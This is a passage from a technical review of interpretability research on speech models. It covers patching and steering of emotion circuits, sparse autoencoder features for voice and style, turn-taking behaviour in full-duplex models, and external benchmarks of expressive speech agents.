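Replacing 32 prefix positions at the first layer gave values of about 1 in both patching directions. This was almost inevitable because the paired runs differ only in the emotion recording, which affects the model through the prefix. A more informative result is that four neighbouring positions accounted for 47 to 73 per cent of the shift, depending on the emotion, the score and the direction of the patch.

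The next step was to find which parts of the network carry the emotion from the prefix to the speech tokens. The model has 24 layers with 480 attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and 24 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations at each position separately. Patching all 504 components one by one would be slow, so Du and colleagues first estimated their effects by attribution. They put the emotional prefix into a neutral run and recorded how much the output of each component *c* changed at each step *t*. They multiplied that change by the gradient, which is how fast the late residual score *R* rises as the output changes, and summed over the steps:

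$$A_c = \sum_t \Delta a_{c,t}\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_{c,t}}.$$

If a component's output rises by 2 and each unit adds 3 to the score, its attribution is 6. This straight-line estimate can be wrong for large changes, so they used it only to choose candidates. They discarded components with weak or inconsistent attributions on eight sentences and kept the top 30 per cent of the rest. This left 23 to 27 components for each emotion, about 5 per cent of the total. They then patched these sets, unchanged, in eight other sentences. For comparison, they patched 20 random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLPs.

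| Emotion | Heads and MLPs selected | Shift recovered (%): selected | Random | Shift removed (%): selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 15 and 9 | 81.4 | 27.8 | 78.4 | 24.2 |
| Happiness | 13 and 10 | 87.6 | 42.1 | 85.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 21 and 6 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 74.7 | 39.5 |

The selected set beat every random set in every test. The random sets still did fairly well, so the emotion is not confined to the selected components. With only 24 MLPs in the model, a random set of nine may also include several of the selected ones. A few components account for most of the shift, and many others add a little. For anger, keeping the top 10 per cent of candidates recovered 70 per cent of the shift, while keeping 90 per cent raised this only to 87 per cent.

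Five or six of the MLPs in each set are in the last six layers. These are close to the activations that the score measures, so a search based on that score will tend to select them.

Thirteen components appear in all three sets. Patching only these recovered 79 to 86 per cent of the full set's effect, and patching only the others recovered 58 or 59 per cent. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, probably because a later component's output already includes the effects of earlier ones. Du and colleagues also patched the shared components with activations from the wrong emotion. The score for the intended emotion fell in 47 of 48 cases, so these components carry different information for different emotions. This is fairly weak evidence, because most foreign activations would probably lower the score. A rise in the score for the other emotion would be stronger evidence.

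### The same internal shift with much less change in pitch

All these percentages describe scores inside the model, so Du and colleagues decoded 24 patched sentences for each emotion to see how the sound changed. Average pitch rose by 2.77 semitones for anger and 3.57 for happiness, and fell by 1.01 for sadness. A voice that averages 200 hertz would shift to about 235, 246 and 189 hertz, respectively. The angry speech was also 3.35 decibels louder and the sad speech 3.04 decibels quieter.

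They then compared patching with steering. At every step, they added the emotion direction to the last layer's activations, choosing the strength to match the internal shift that patching had caused.

| Emotion | Internal shift: patching | Steering | Pitch change in semitones: patching | Steering | Steering as share of patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 51.0 | 56.9 | +2.77 | +0.74 | 27 |
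| Happiness | 57.5 | 62.1 | +3.57 | +0.83 | 23 |
| Sadness | 32.4 | 35.1 | −1.01 | −0.17 | 17 |

Steering moved the internal score slightly further than patching did, but it changed the pitch only about a fifth as much. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has just two numbers, the score measures only the first, and pitch depends mostly on the second. If patching changes the activation by (3, 4) and steering changes it by (3, 0), both raise the score by 3, but only patching changes the pitch much.

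Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that steering worked better. A developer who monitors a voice model's activations for signs of anger could make the same mistake. The main result has the same problem, because the 74 to 88 per cent in the component tests is a share of this score. The pitch changes are relative to neutral speech, not to speech made with the full emotional reference, so the selected components could carry well under 80 per cent of the emotion that people hear.

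The comparison isn't entirely fair, because steering changed only the last layer, while patching changed components throughout the network. Verdini and colleagues steered speaking rate most successfully about halfway through a model, so steering a middle layer of IndexTTS2 might change the pitch more.

The choice of recordings is a more serious limitation. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the pair of inputs, the measure of success and the size of the piece replaced. Du and colleagues used one speaker and one reference recording for each emotion. If the angry recording was also the loudest, components that carry loudness would look like components for anger. The tests could not reveal this because they used new sentences with the same recordings.

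Evidence from listeners is also limited, because the only listener was one of the researchers, who picked the patched version as more emotional in all 24 blind comparisons. The classifier emotion2vec detected more happiness and sadness, but its result for anger was consistent with no change. In a small check on another system, LLaSA-1B, patching the prefix for anger recovered 86 per cent of the shift in the speech tokens. That check tested where the emotion enters the model, but not which heads and MLPs carry it.

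### Timing in text-to-speech

Text-to-speech models also have to track which part of the text they are speaking. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes attention heads in Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2 that link each speech token to its corresponding text, and finds that in one Qwen3-TTS model the same heads do this for different texts and voices. CosyVoice 2 has similar heads in its middle layers. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (2025) hypothesizes that these heads matter most for keeping speech and text aligned.

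The evidence for these heads comes from attention patterns, which show where a head draws information from but not whether the speech depends on that information. The same limitation applies to *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?* (2026), which traces attention from the words of a style description to moments in the speech. Attention to "loud" rises and falls with the energy of the sound (correlation 0.64). Patching those attention patterns would test whether they make the speech loud.

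### Emotion in Moshi with the words held fixed

In Moshi, the same context vector influences both the words and the sound, so a change in tone may simply result from a change in wording. To rule this out in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Pulak Kuli forced 720 emotionally neutral sentences through Moshi's text stream and steered only the large temporal transformer. The steering vectors came from runs in which Kuli replaced Moshi's own audio tokens with those of real emotional recordings. The table gives average probabilities from emotion2vec.

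| Emotion requested | Probability of that emotion | Probability of happiness | Real recordings of the requested emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.633 |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.448 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 | 0.458 |

Random vectors of the same size had little effect. Changing the temporal transformer's state can therefore change Moshi's tone without changing its words, though Kuli had good control only over sadness. Steered speech appeared sadder than real sad speech because Kuli excluded short clips of generated speech but not of real speech. In another set of real recordings, with short clips excluded, the average was 0.720.

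The classifier labelled speech steered towards anger or surprise as happy because the vectors for these three emotions are so similar. Kuli built each vector twice, from two separate groups of speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. A probe could still distinguish anger, happiness and surprise 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The differences were present in the activations, but averaging mostly captured what the three emotions had in common. Removing half of that common part raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288, but removing all of it left almost no anger.

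Mimi also limits what steering can achieve. When Kuli converted real angry recordings into Moshi's audio tokens and decoded them, the speech kept only 40 per cent of its anger score, compared with 85 per cent for happiness. Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi and no human listeners. The model's word error rate was 24 per cent before steering and 51 per cent when steered towards sadness, so some of the apparent sadness may be a side effect of damaged speech.

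### When conversational models start to speak

Full-duplex models also have to time their speech around another person's. In *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, Nishi (2026) examined what happens when a user asks for a joke, hears the answer and then says nothing for five minutes. Moshi started speaking again in 30 per cent of 40 trials, and PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built from Moshi, did so in 27.5 per cent.

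In the 80-millisecond step before each of the 23 onsets, the probability of producing a word was at most 3.5 in 10 billion. In the next step, it jumped to at least 96 per cent. The onsets are therefore unlikely to come from a tiny, constant chance of speech adding up over a long silence. Even at 3.5 in 10 billion per step, a five-minute silence would contain speech only about once in a million trials.

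The input was digital silence throughout, so nothing the user did can explain the jump. Nishi attributes it to the model's own accumulated output, which it receives back at every step. The onsets came 27 to 268 seconds into the silence, which is evidence against a fixed time limit. The experiment doesn't show what in the history triggers them. One could find out by replacing parts of the history just before an onset and checking whether the jump disappears.

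Nishi intervened on the user's audio by muting the user's last utterance in a parallel run. At each speech onset, the software compared the model's word probabilities in the two runs. If muting made little difference, the model was not responding to the user, and the software blocked the speech. This blocked every spurious onset in the test trials, 225 for Moshi and 95 for PersonaPlex, and preserved nearly all the real answers. The trials used one request and background noise from one microphone. The method could also block a legitimate delayed reply, for example if the user asked the model to wait ten seconds and then kept talking.

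### Listening while speaking

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite problem, in which a model keeps talking and misses the start of an interruption. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens those activations favour. PersonaPlex's middle layers favoured the user's next words while the model was listening and its own output while it was speaking. For instance, after "their", these layers favoured "pro" just before the user said "pros".

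When a user interrupted, the middle layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch from speaking to listening. Chang and colleagues tested the effects of this delay with questions that put the key word first, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" They then added a vector pointing from the speaking state to the listening state for only three steps, starting when the interruption began.

| Model | Correct answers (%): no interruption | Interrupted | Interrupted and steered | Replies that mention the first word (%): no interruption | Interrupted | Interrupted and steered |
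|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 49 | 28 | 45 | 74 | 40 | 72 |
| Moshi | 43 | 22 | 34 | 67 | 29 | 64 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 10 | 3 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 24 |

Since steering restored most of the lost first words in PersonaPlex and Moshi, the slow switch is probably a cause of the failure and not just a sign of it. Raon-SpeechChat answered more questions correctly with steering than without any interruption. The vector may therefore also help in some other way, although the numbers are small enough that the difference could be partly due to chance.

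In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's audio tokens. Over 2,880 simulated conversations, they measured the similarity of the two copies' final-layer activations on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity peaked at about 0.5 when they compared the same moment in both copies, and fell to about 0.25 when they shifted one copy's activations by several seconds. Randomly changing the tokens passed between the copies reduced similarity further.

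Riera and colleagues also trained probes on earlier activations to predict when a stretch of speech would end and whether the same speaker would then continue. The probes did better than chance with activations from almost two seconds earlier, for both Moshi's speech and its partner's. Riera and colleagues consider the results for predictions made long in advance optimistic, because all the conversations were short and about booking a medical appointment, so the probes could have learned their typical rhythm. They did not test whether altering the activations changed the timing of turns, so it is unclear whether Moshi uses this information.

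### Text in the middle of speech models

Some speech language models are trained on sequences that switch between written words and speech tokens, a method called interleaving. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied the logit lens to an interleaved model built on Llama 3.2. As the model processed speech, its first layers favoured speech tokens, the layers from about the 2nd to the 25th favoured text, and the last few favoured speech tokens again. For 62 per cent of spoken words, the written form was among the ten most favoured tokens at some layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. Given the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the model favoured "London" internally before producing any speech.

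The effect depended on training. The figure was about 49 per cent for a model that started from a trained text model and learned from data that was one-third interleaved. It was 4 per cent when the training data contained speech and text but no interleaving, and 2 per cent when a model trained on the interleaved data started from random weights. The return to speech tokens in the last layers fits the design of MOSS-Speech, which has separate speech and text branches in those layers.

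A middle stage that works in text could lose much of the speaker's tone, since written words leave out most of it. But the activations could also carry prosody alongside the words, and the logit lens might miss it because it can only detect what resembles an output token. Sternberg and colleagues did not test how the text stage affects the sound of the speech. They found that models with more internal transcription answered more factual questions correctly, but they note that this correlation doesn't show that the models use the transcription.

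### Between the Thinker and the Talker

No published study appears to have copied activations between a Thinker and a Talker to find out which one sets the tone of voice. The closest evidence comes from Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to repeat neutral recordings with a given emotion and looked for neurons in its language model that were especially active when it succeeded. They then doubled the output of the most selective 0.5 per cent.

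Two automatic judges detected the requested emotion 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points more often than before, while doubling random neurons added at most 0.5 points. Twenty listeners preferred the altered speech in 62 per cent of comparisons and the original in 27 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure in the speech-synthesis module, presumably the Talker, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. They conclude that emotion is easier to control on the language-model side.

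This doesn't show that the Thinker's hidden representations carry the tone. The word error rate, which Zhao and colleagues calculated from the model's written text, rose from 19 to almost 30 per cent. The altered Thinker was writing different words, and the Talker may have been responding to those. The negative result for the synthesis module is also weak evidence, because emotion there might depend on attention heads or on many more neurons. The Talker does have some influence, since *EmoOmni* (2026) reports that different Talkers given the same Thinker, text and instructions differ in how well their speech conveys emotion.

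Qwen2.5-Omni would be the best system for a decisive experiment, because its Talker receives the Thinker's hidden representations directly. Developers can already control what passes between them. For *SHANKS* (2025), they kept the model's unspoken reasoning from the Talker by passing on only the tokens and hidden states of the reply. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Record two versions of a conversation with the same words. In one the user is patient, and in the other the user is exasperated. Force the Thinker to reply "I'm fine" in both, so that the words and token positions match.
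2. Generate the speech with the same voice and random seed, and confirm that the two replies sound different. If they don't, there is nothing to trace.
3. Run the patient version again, but give the Talker the hidden representations of "I'm fine" from the exasperated version. Leave everything else it receives unchanged.
4. Do the reverse, giving the Talker the exasperated version's representations of the earlier conversation and the patient version's representations of the reply.
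5. Repeat with many conversations and replies, patching in both directions. As controls, swap representations between two patient conversations and add random changes of the same size.

If step 3 made "I'm fine" sound irritated, the tone would have reached the Talker through states the Thinker computed while generating the reply. If only step 4 did, the Talker would be computing the tone from the conversation. Both routes could contribute, and the recovery formula from the IndexTTS2 study would give each one's share, with pitch or listeners' ratings replacing the internal score.

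The replacements need to be selective. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studied how audio-language models understand prosody, reports that patching a late layer at the answer position shifted the answer in the expected direction, while patching every position sometimes shifted it the opposite way. A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because the Thinker may lose the user's tone before it writes anything. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced speaking style through four audio-language models and found that all of them encoded it strongly at the input stage, but only some preserved it in the language model. A probe on the Thinker's hidden representations would show whether the patient and exasperated versions still differ when the Talker receives them.

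## Finding features for voice and style with sparse autoencoders

To build a steering vector for anger or speed, researchers need recordings already sorted into angry and neutral, or fast and slow. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on unsorted recordings because it learns a dictionary of features by reconstructing a model's activations. Researchers then work out what the features represent.

### Training the autoencoder

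Diwan and colleagues used a common version. For an activation *x*, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} f + b,$$

where *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The first formula scores every feature against the activation, keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The second adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training reduces the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction, so the dictionary fills with directions that recur in the model's activations.

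Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 3, 4 and 5. If only one feature may stay active, the autoencoder keeps the third and rebuilds the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With only the first two directions, it would need both features. A dictionary with more directions than the activation has numbers can give each common combination of those numbers its own feature.

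Some features stop activating early in training, which would leave part of the dictionary unused. Diwan and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective that trains inactive features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and their choice affects what they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders on the same system, one with 4,096 features and the other with 10,240. The larger one reconstructed the activations more accurately but spread emotion across more features. The features found therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's settings, not only on the speech model.

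### Labelling features for text, sound or both

A speech-token model processes text and speech in one sequence, so a feature may respond to a written word, a sound or both. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) sorted features of CosyVoice 3, the successor to CosyVoice 2, by where they respond. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active for each token. For each feature, they found the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 80 per cent of those positions were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20 per cent were, and mixed otherwise.

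Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from its five strongest examples. It received the surrounding words for text features, one-second clips for audio features, and both for mixed ones. At layer 20 of 24, the text labels included four-digit years and the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker. The audio labels included the sound "k" and laughter. One mixed feature responded to the word "middle" in both writing and speech.

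To test a label, Gemini rated how well further examples matched it, some from the feature itself and others from unrelated features. The score is the probability that a genuine example gets a higher rating than an unrelated one, so random ratings would score 0.5. Text labels scored 0.921, audio labels 0.653 and mixed labels 0.558. Audio labels may score lower than text labels because a one-second clip contains 25 speech tokens of 40 milliseconds each, and Gemini has to infer which one activated the feature.

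The same Gemini model wrote the labels and scored them. If it misidentifies breathy voices as whispering in both labeling and scoring, a wrong label passes the test. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for human checks. The problem matters less for text, where anyone can see whether the word "British" appears.

The proportions of text, audio and mixed features changed with depth. Mixed features fell from 47 per cent at layer 12 to 4 per cent at layer 20, where 74 per cent were audio features. In the last layer, 83 per cent were text features, which is odd for a layer that has to produce speech tokens. The sequences from that layer were shorter and consisted mostly of text, so the high percentage may be due more to the sample than to the model.

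### Steering three features

Koriagin and colleagues raised or lowered single features at layer 20 while the model generated speech from ten texts in each of 40 voices. They used other networks to assess laughter and gender in the resulting audio.

| Feature | Measure | Lowered | Not steered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | – | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
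| Speech rate | Seconds of voiced speech | 10.57 | 3.96 | 2.75 |

These effects are large, but they came from large interventions. The steering strength was 60 times the feature's activation scale for laughter and 50 times for the others. If that scale is close to the feature's typical value, steering put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The software also replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured only 82 per cent of the variation at layer 20. As with steering vectors, these effects don't show that the model normally produces laughter, gender or pace through these features.

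### Why good predictors can be poor controls

Diwan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders do better than simpler methods. They compared the autoencoders mainly with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and also with randomly chosen directions. They probed six voice-cloning models for 55 concepts that software can measure, such as high pitch or background noise, and 21 that people had labelled, such as whispering or a British accent.

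When probes could use every feature, they predicted the measured concepts better from PCA components or random directions than from autoencoder features. When they could use only two, they predicted the human-labelled concepts better from autoencoder features than from PCA components in all six models, but the measured concepts only in Qwen3-TTS. The comparison may slightly favour PCA because Diwan and colleagues summarised each recording by the average of each PCA component but the maximum of each autoencoder feature. Concepts such as mean pitch are probably easier to predict from an average.

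They then steered each of the 55 measured concepts with its two best predictors. They reduced the steering strength steadily to zero over the utterance because constant steering made the pitch of Qwen3-TTS climb. Loudness, noise and pitch responded well, but accent and emotion changed little. In Qwen3-TTS and two Fish Audio models, autoencoder features changed the target concept about as much as PCA did, with fewer side effects. An ordinary difference-of-means vector had even fewer side effects. In Higgs TTS 3, steering with autoencoder features badly damaged the speech.

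How well a feature predicted a concept was only weakly related, if at all, to how well it controlled that concept. Across the 55 concepts, the rank correlation between the two was 0.20 and 0.22 at two layers of Qwen3-TTS, and −0.07 and 0.00 in the Fish models. For example, two features at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS predicted the duration of a recording well but barely changed it when steered. This may be because the predictions used each feature's maximum value. A longer recording gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, so many features could predict duration without influencing it. Verdini and colleagues found a similar gap between layers for speaking rate.

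Random directions are the extreme case, because they worked well in probes and had almost no effect in steering. The explanation is mostly geometry. An activation in the smaller Qwen3-TTS has 1,024 numbers, and Diwan and colleagues used 4,096 random directions at layer 19. Let *R* be the matrix with those directions as its rows. A probe that could read a concept from *x* with weights *w* can read it equally well from the random projections *Rx*, by using the weights

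$$u = R(R^{\top}R)^{-1}w, \qquad\text{since}\qquad u^{\top}Rx = w^{\top}x.$$

The projections lose no information, and the probe recombines them into whatever direction is useful. Its success shows that the activation contains the probed information, but is not evidence about any single random direction.

Steering used only two of the directions. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Even the best aligned of 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.12 with the direction that controls pitch, so nearly 99 per cent of the squared length of a push along it would lie in other directions. The pushes were also modest because Diwan and colleagues scaled each one by how much the activations normally vary along that direction. By construction, activations vary a great deal along the leading PCA components, but they vary only by an average amount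 along a random direction.

A learned feature can also predict a property of speech without controlling it. Male voices in the training data tend to have low pitch, so a feature for male narrators would predict low pitch even if the model didn't use that feature to set pitch.

### Features for emotion

Du, Shi and colleagues, who also traced the emotion circuit in IndexTTS2, trained their autoencoder on 56,000 utterances from that system. These covered every combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. They then scored each feature *i* for each emotion *e* by how much more often it appeared in emotional sentences than in their neutral partners:

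$$\Delta_i^{(e)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf 1_i^{(e)}(u) - \mathbf 1_i^{(\text{neutral})}(u)\Big),$$

where the indicator is 1 if the feature is active anywhere in sentence *u*. Most features scored close to zero. For anger, the six best features all scored 1, which means that they were active in every angry sentence and in none of the neutral ones. Such a perfect score could also come from something else that the angry reference recordings had in common, such as loudness.

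The six best features for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap. The earlier patching study found 13 components that all three emotions shared. The two results are compatible because one attention head can write different directions into the activations for different emotions.

Raising one selected feature increased average pitch from 168 to 191 hertz and made the voice louder, without a significant change in duration. To produce a full emotion, Du, Shi and colleagues raised all six features together. The table compares this with a difference-of-means vector and with six features chosen at random. The first three columns of figures show similarity to real emotional speech, as measured by the classifier emotion2vec, and the last shows ratings by 20 listeners.

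| Steered with | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Accuracy of emotion, rated 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

The selected features had only a tiny advantage over the difference of means. When applied strongly, they produced a word error rate of 0.57 per cent, compared with 2.86 per cent for the difference of means. The random features also did much better on the automatic scores than they did with listeners, so small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

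Du, Shi and colleagues also lowered the features in emotional speech to make it neutral. This worked, but for sadness, lowering six random features worked almost as well (0.939 against 0.941 for similarity to neutral speech). Their formula subtracts a fixed amount from each feature even when the feature is inactive, so it can push a feature below zero, which never happens in the autoencoder's own output. As with the erasure formula in EmoSteer-TTS, the speech can become neutral even if the model had not been relying on those features.

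### Features for kinds of voice

Diwan and colleagues also looked for properties not listed in advance. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash five recordings that strongly activated a feature of Qwen3-TTS and five that did not, and asked what distinguished the two sets. They counted a feature as validated if it passed three tests. Gemini had to pick out an unrelated recording from 11 in at least three of five attempts, apply the label correctly to at least 75 per cent of new recordings, and produce a similar label when it started again.

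Of 500 autoencoder features, 92 passed, compared with 17 random directions and one PCA component. Testing the remaining autoencoder features at that layer brought the autoencoder's total to 684. PCA could steer speech about as well as the autoencoder, so a direction can control speech without corresponding to anything Gemini can describe.

Gemini again both wrote and judged the labels, but this time people checked a sample. They matched recordings to labels correctly 64.4 per cent of the time for validated features and 51.0 per cent for the others, where chance was 50. The validated labels therefore describe something listeners can hear, though much less reliably than Gemini's own results suggest.

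Of the first 92 validated features, 72 corresponded to kinds of voice, such as male audiobook narrators, breathy female storytellers or sports commentators. The others covered accents, laughter, recording conditions and styles such as whispering. The voice features did not identify individuals. The recordings that activated a validated feature typically came from about 26 speaker labels, although one person can have several labels in some collections. Gemini may be better at detecting and describing timbre than other properties, so the true share of voice features could be lower.

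### Where voice identity enters a two-stage system

Koriagin and colleagues changed the apparent gender of a voice with one feature in the speech-token model of CosyVoice 3. Features for kinds of voice are unsurprising in Qwen3-TTS, whose backbone can receive a speaker embedding, but they are harder to explain in CosyVoice. In CosyVoice 2, only the flow-matching decoder receives a speaker embedding. When Du and colleagues removed the embedding from the speech-token model, the character error rate in Chinese fell from 2.96 to 2.56 per cent, while speaker similarity barely changed, from 0.808 to 0.804. They concluded that the decoder supplies most of the speaker's identity. They also tried to train a classifier to identify speakers from the tokens, but it never converged.

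*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does not appear to bring the embedding back. It mentions speaker embeddings only for the decoder, and it associates timbre mainly with the decoder too. Du, Gao and colleagues did change the tokeniser, which they trained on 530,000 hours of speech, mostly for speech recognition, with 11,000 hours for speaker analysis and 48,000 for emotion recognition. With quantised speech, the resulting model identified a speaker's gender correctly 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for the original model without quantisation. The tokens therefore carry gender information, though less than the unquantised representation does.

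*The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective from Alibaba, points out that the speech-token model still depended on the reference recording after the embedding was removed, because it still received the recording's tokens. If those tokens are typical of men's speech, the most likely continuation is more such tokens, and the model needs some internal record of this. Koriagin and colleagues steered the positions that held the reference recording as well as the new speech, so they may have changed the model's representation of the reference speaker.

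The failed classifier in CosyVoice 2 doesn't rule this out, because telling one speaker from many others takes far more information than telling men from women. *DSA-Tokenizer* (2026) supports the more modest conclusion that CosyVoice 2's tokens are oriented more towards words, while a tokeniser trained to reconstruct sound keeps more information about the speaker. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) also notes that tokens like CosyVoice's preserve more of how a person speaks than a transcript would.

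The gender feature could also come from written instructions. Du, Gao and colleagues trained CosyVoice 3 on 5,000 hours of speech with descriptions of style, and common descriptions included "girl", "witch" and "knight". The model may have learned which speech tokens go with such words. Du, Gao and colleagues say that written instructions can't control timbre, so a feature learned this way would have to work through pitch, intonation and pronunciation.

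That limit suggests that the feature may instead change prosody and leave much of the voice unchanged. Raising the pitch could be enough to change a gender classifier's output. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 listeners and found that frequencies between 1 and 8 kilohertz and the resonances of the vocal tract dominated their perception of who was speaking. If steering raised the pitch of a man's voice but kept those resonances, a classifier might label the voice female even though a friend could still recognise him.

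Whatever the feature represents, it could affect CosyVoice 3's speech only by changing which speech tokens were chosen. The decoder still had the original speaker's embedding and reference spectrogram, but the tokens had more influence on the classifier's output. Du, Gao and colleagues provide separate evidence that tokens can make a voice less like its reference. They trained the same architecture with different tokenisers on 3,000 hours of speech. Speaker similarity in English was 0.614 with CosyVoice 3's tokens but 0.261 with tokens from W2v-BERT 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled speech. They attribute the drop to acoustic detail in the W2v-BERT tokens interfering with the reference.

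Most plausibly, the speech-token model tracks broad properties of the speaker, such as gender, and expresses them mainly through prosody, while the decoder adds most of the timbre that distinguishes one man from another. Measuring pitch, vocal-tract resonances and speaker similarity in the steered speech would test this. If steering changed the resonances as well as the pitch, the tokens would carry more of the voice than proposed here.

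The division is becoming less clear in newer systems. Chen and colleagues describe how the decoder in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS receives the speech-token model's hidden states instead of the token embeddings, and how joint training adjusts those states to reduce the decoder's errors. A feature for gender or voice type could then alter the sound without changing any tokens, and a safeguard that inspected only the tokens would miss it.

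## Testing speech agents from the outside

Researchers can patch or steer a voice model only if they have its weights. With most commercial systems, they can only send in speech and measure what comes back. Such tests can cover many more models, but a poor result can have several causes.

### Three failures that sound the same

Suppose a user says "I just bumped into my ex" in a sad voice, and the assistant answers "Oh, how did it go?" as brightly as if this were good news. Any of three failures could produce that reply:

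- Perception: the model did not detect the sadness.
- Hand-over: the model detected the sadness, but this had no effect on the part that controls delivery.
- Rendering: the part that controls delivery received a signal to sound gentle but couldn't produce a gentle voice.

To find the cause, a tester could record 40 people saying the sentence, once sadly and once with delight, and run three tests. In the first, the model names the tone of each recording. In the second, it says "Oh, how did it go?" gently and then brightly, and the tester measures the difference in speed. In the third, it answers every recording with those same words in whatever tone seems suitable, and the tester measures the difference in speed between its replies to the sad and delighted recordings. The table gives invented results for three assistants, each with one of the failures.

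| Failure | Tones named correctly (%) | Speed difference on request (words a minute) | Speed difference in replies (words a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Hand-over | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Rendering | 90 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell the three assistants apart by their replies alone. A real model could also have several of these failures at once, so fixing one might make no audible difference.

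The example sentence comes from *ParaS2S* (2025), which describes a benchmark of neutral sentences, each spoken in two contrasting tones that call for different replies. The benchmark assesses the content and style of the spoken reply, so it can detect an unsuitable reply, but finding the cause requires separate tests of perception and rendering.

### Speaking to suit a scene

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OmniACBench*, ran a fuller set of tests on eight open models. Each model received a neutral written sentence to read aloud, a spoken instruction naming the aspect of delivery to adjust, and an image that implied how to adjust it. For speaking rate, a pot boiling over called for fast speech and a scene with an elderly person called for slow speech. The score is the difference between the average rates in words per minute:

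$$\Delta\mathrm{WPM} = \overline{\mathrm{WPM}}_{\text{fast}} - \overline{\mathrm{WPM}}_{\text{slow}}.$$

Human readers scored 66. The best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 6.4, and the other seven scored between −2.8 and 0.9. The models were no better at whispering when the image showed a place such as a library. People passed an acoustic test for whispering 97 per cent of the time, and no model passed it more than 1.7 per cent of the time.

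The models could do the separate parts of the task. When they received only the script, their word error rates were 0.09 to 0.14, and adding the spoken instruction barely changed them. In a multiple-choice test, the models picked the delivery that suited the image 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

In the full task, however, word error rates rose to between 1.04 and 5.96, compared with 0.05 for people. If these figures are fractions, as the human score suggests, the models must have added many words. The average script was only 37 characters long, so a model that described the picture before reading the script could easily score this badly. Some of the flat speaking rates may therefore come from models misunderstanding the task rather than being unable to adapt their delivery.

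Kim and colleagues then simplified the task in steps. They replaced the spoken instruction with text, replaced the image with keywords, did both together, and finally asked for the delivery directly, for example by telling the model to speak as fast as possible. The results differed between models and between aspects of speech:

- Qwen3-Omni and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni changed their speed substantially when asked directly, but hardly at all when they had to infer the speed, even from text. This is a hand-over failure, since they could interpret the images and could vary their speed.
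- MiniCPM-o 4.5 could infer a suitable speed when all the context was written, but did worse when part of it came as speech or an image.
- No model could change its timbre to suit a requested age and sex, even when asked directly. This looks like a rendering failure, although it may be deliberate in systems that offer only fixed voices.

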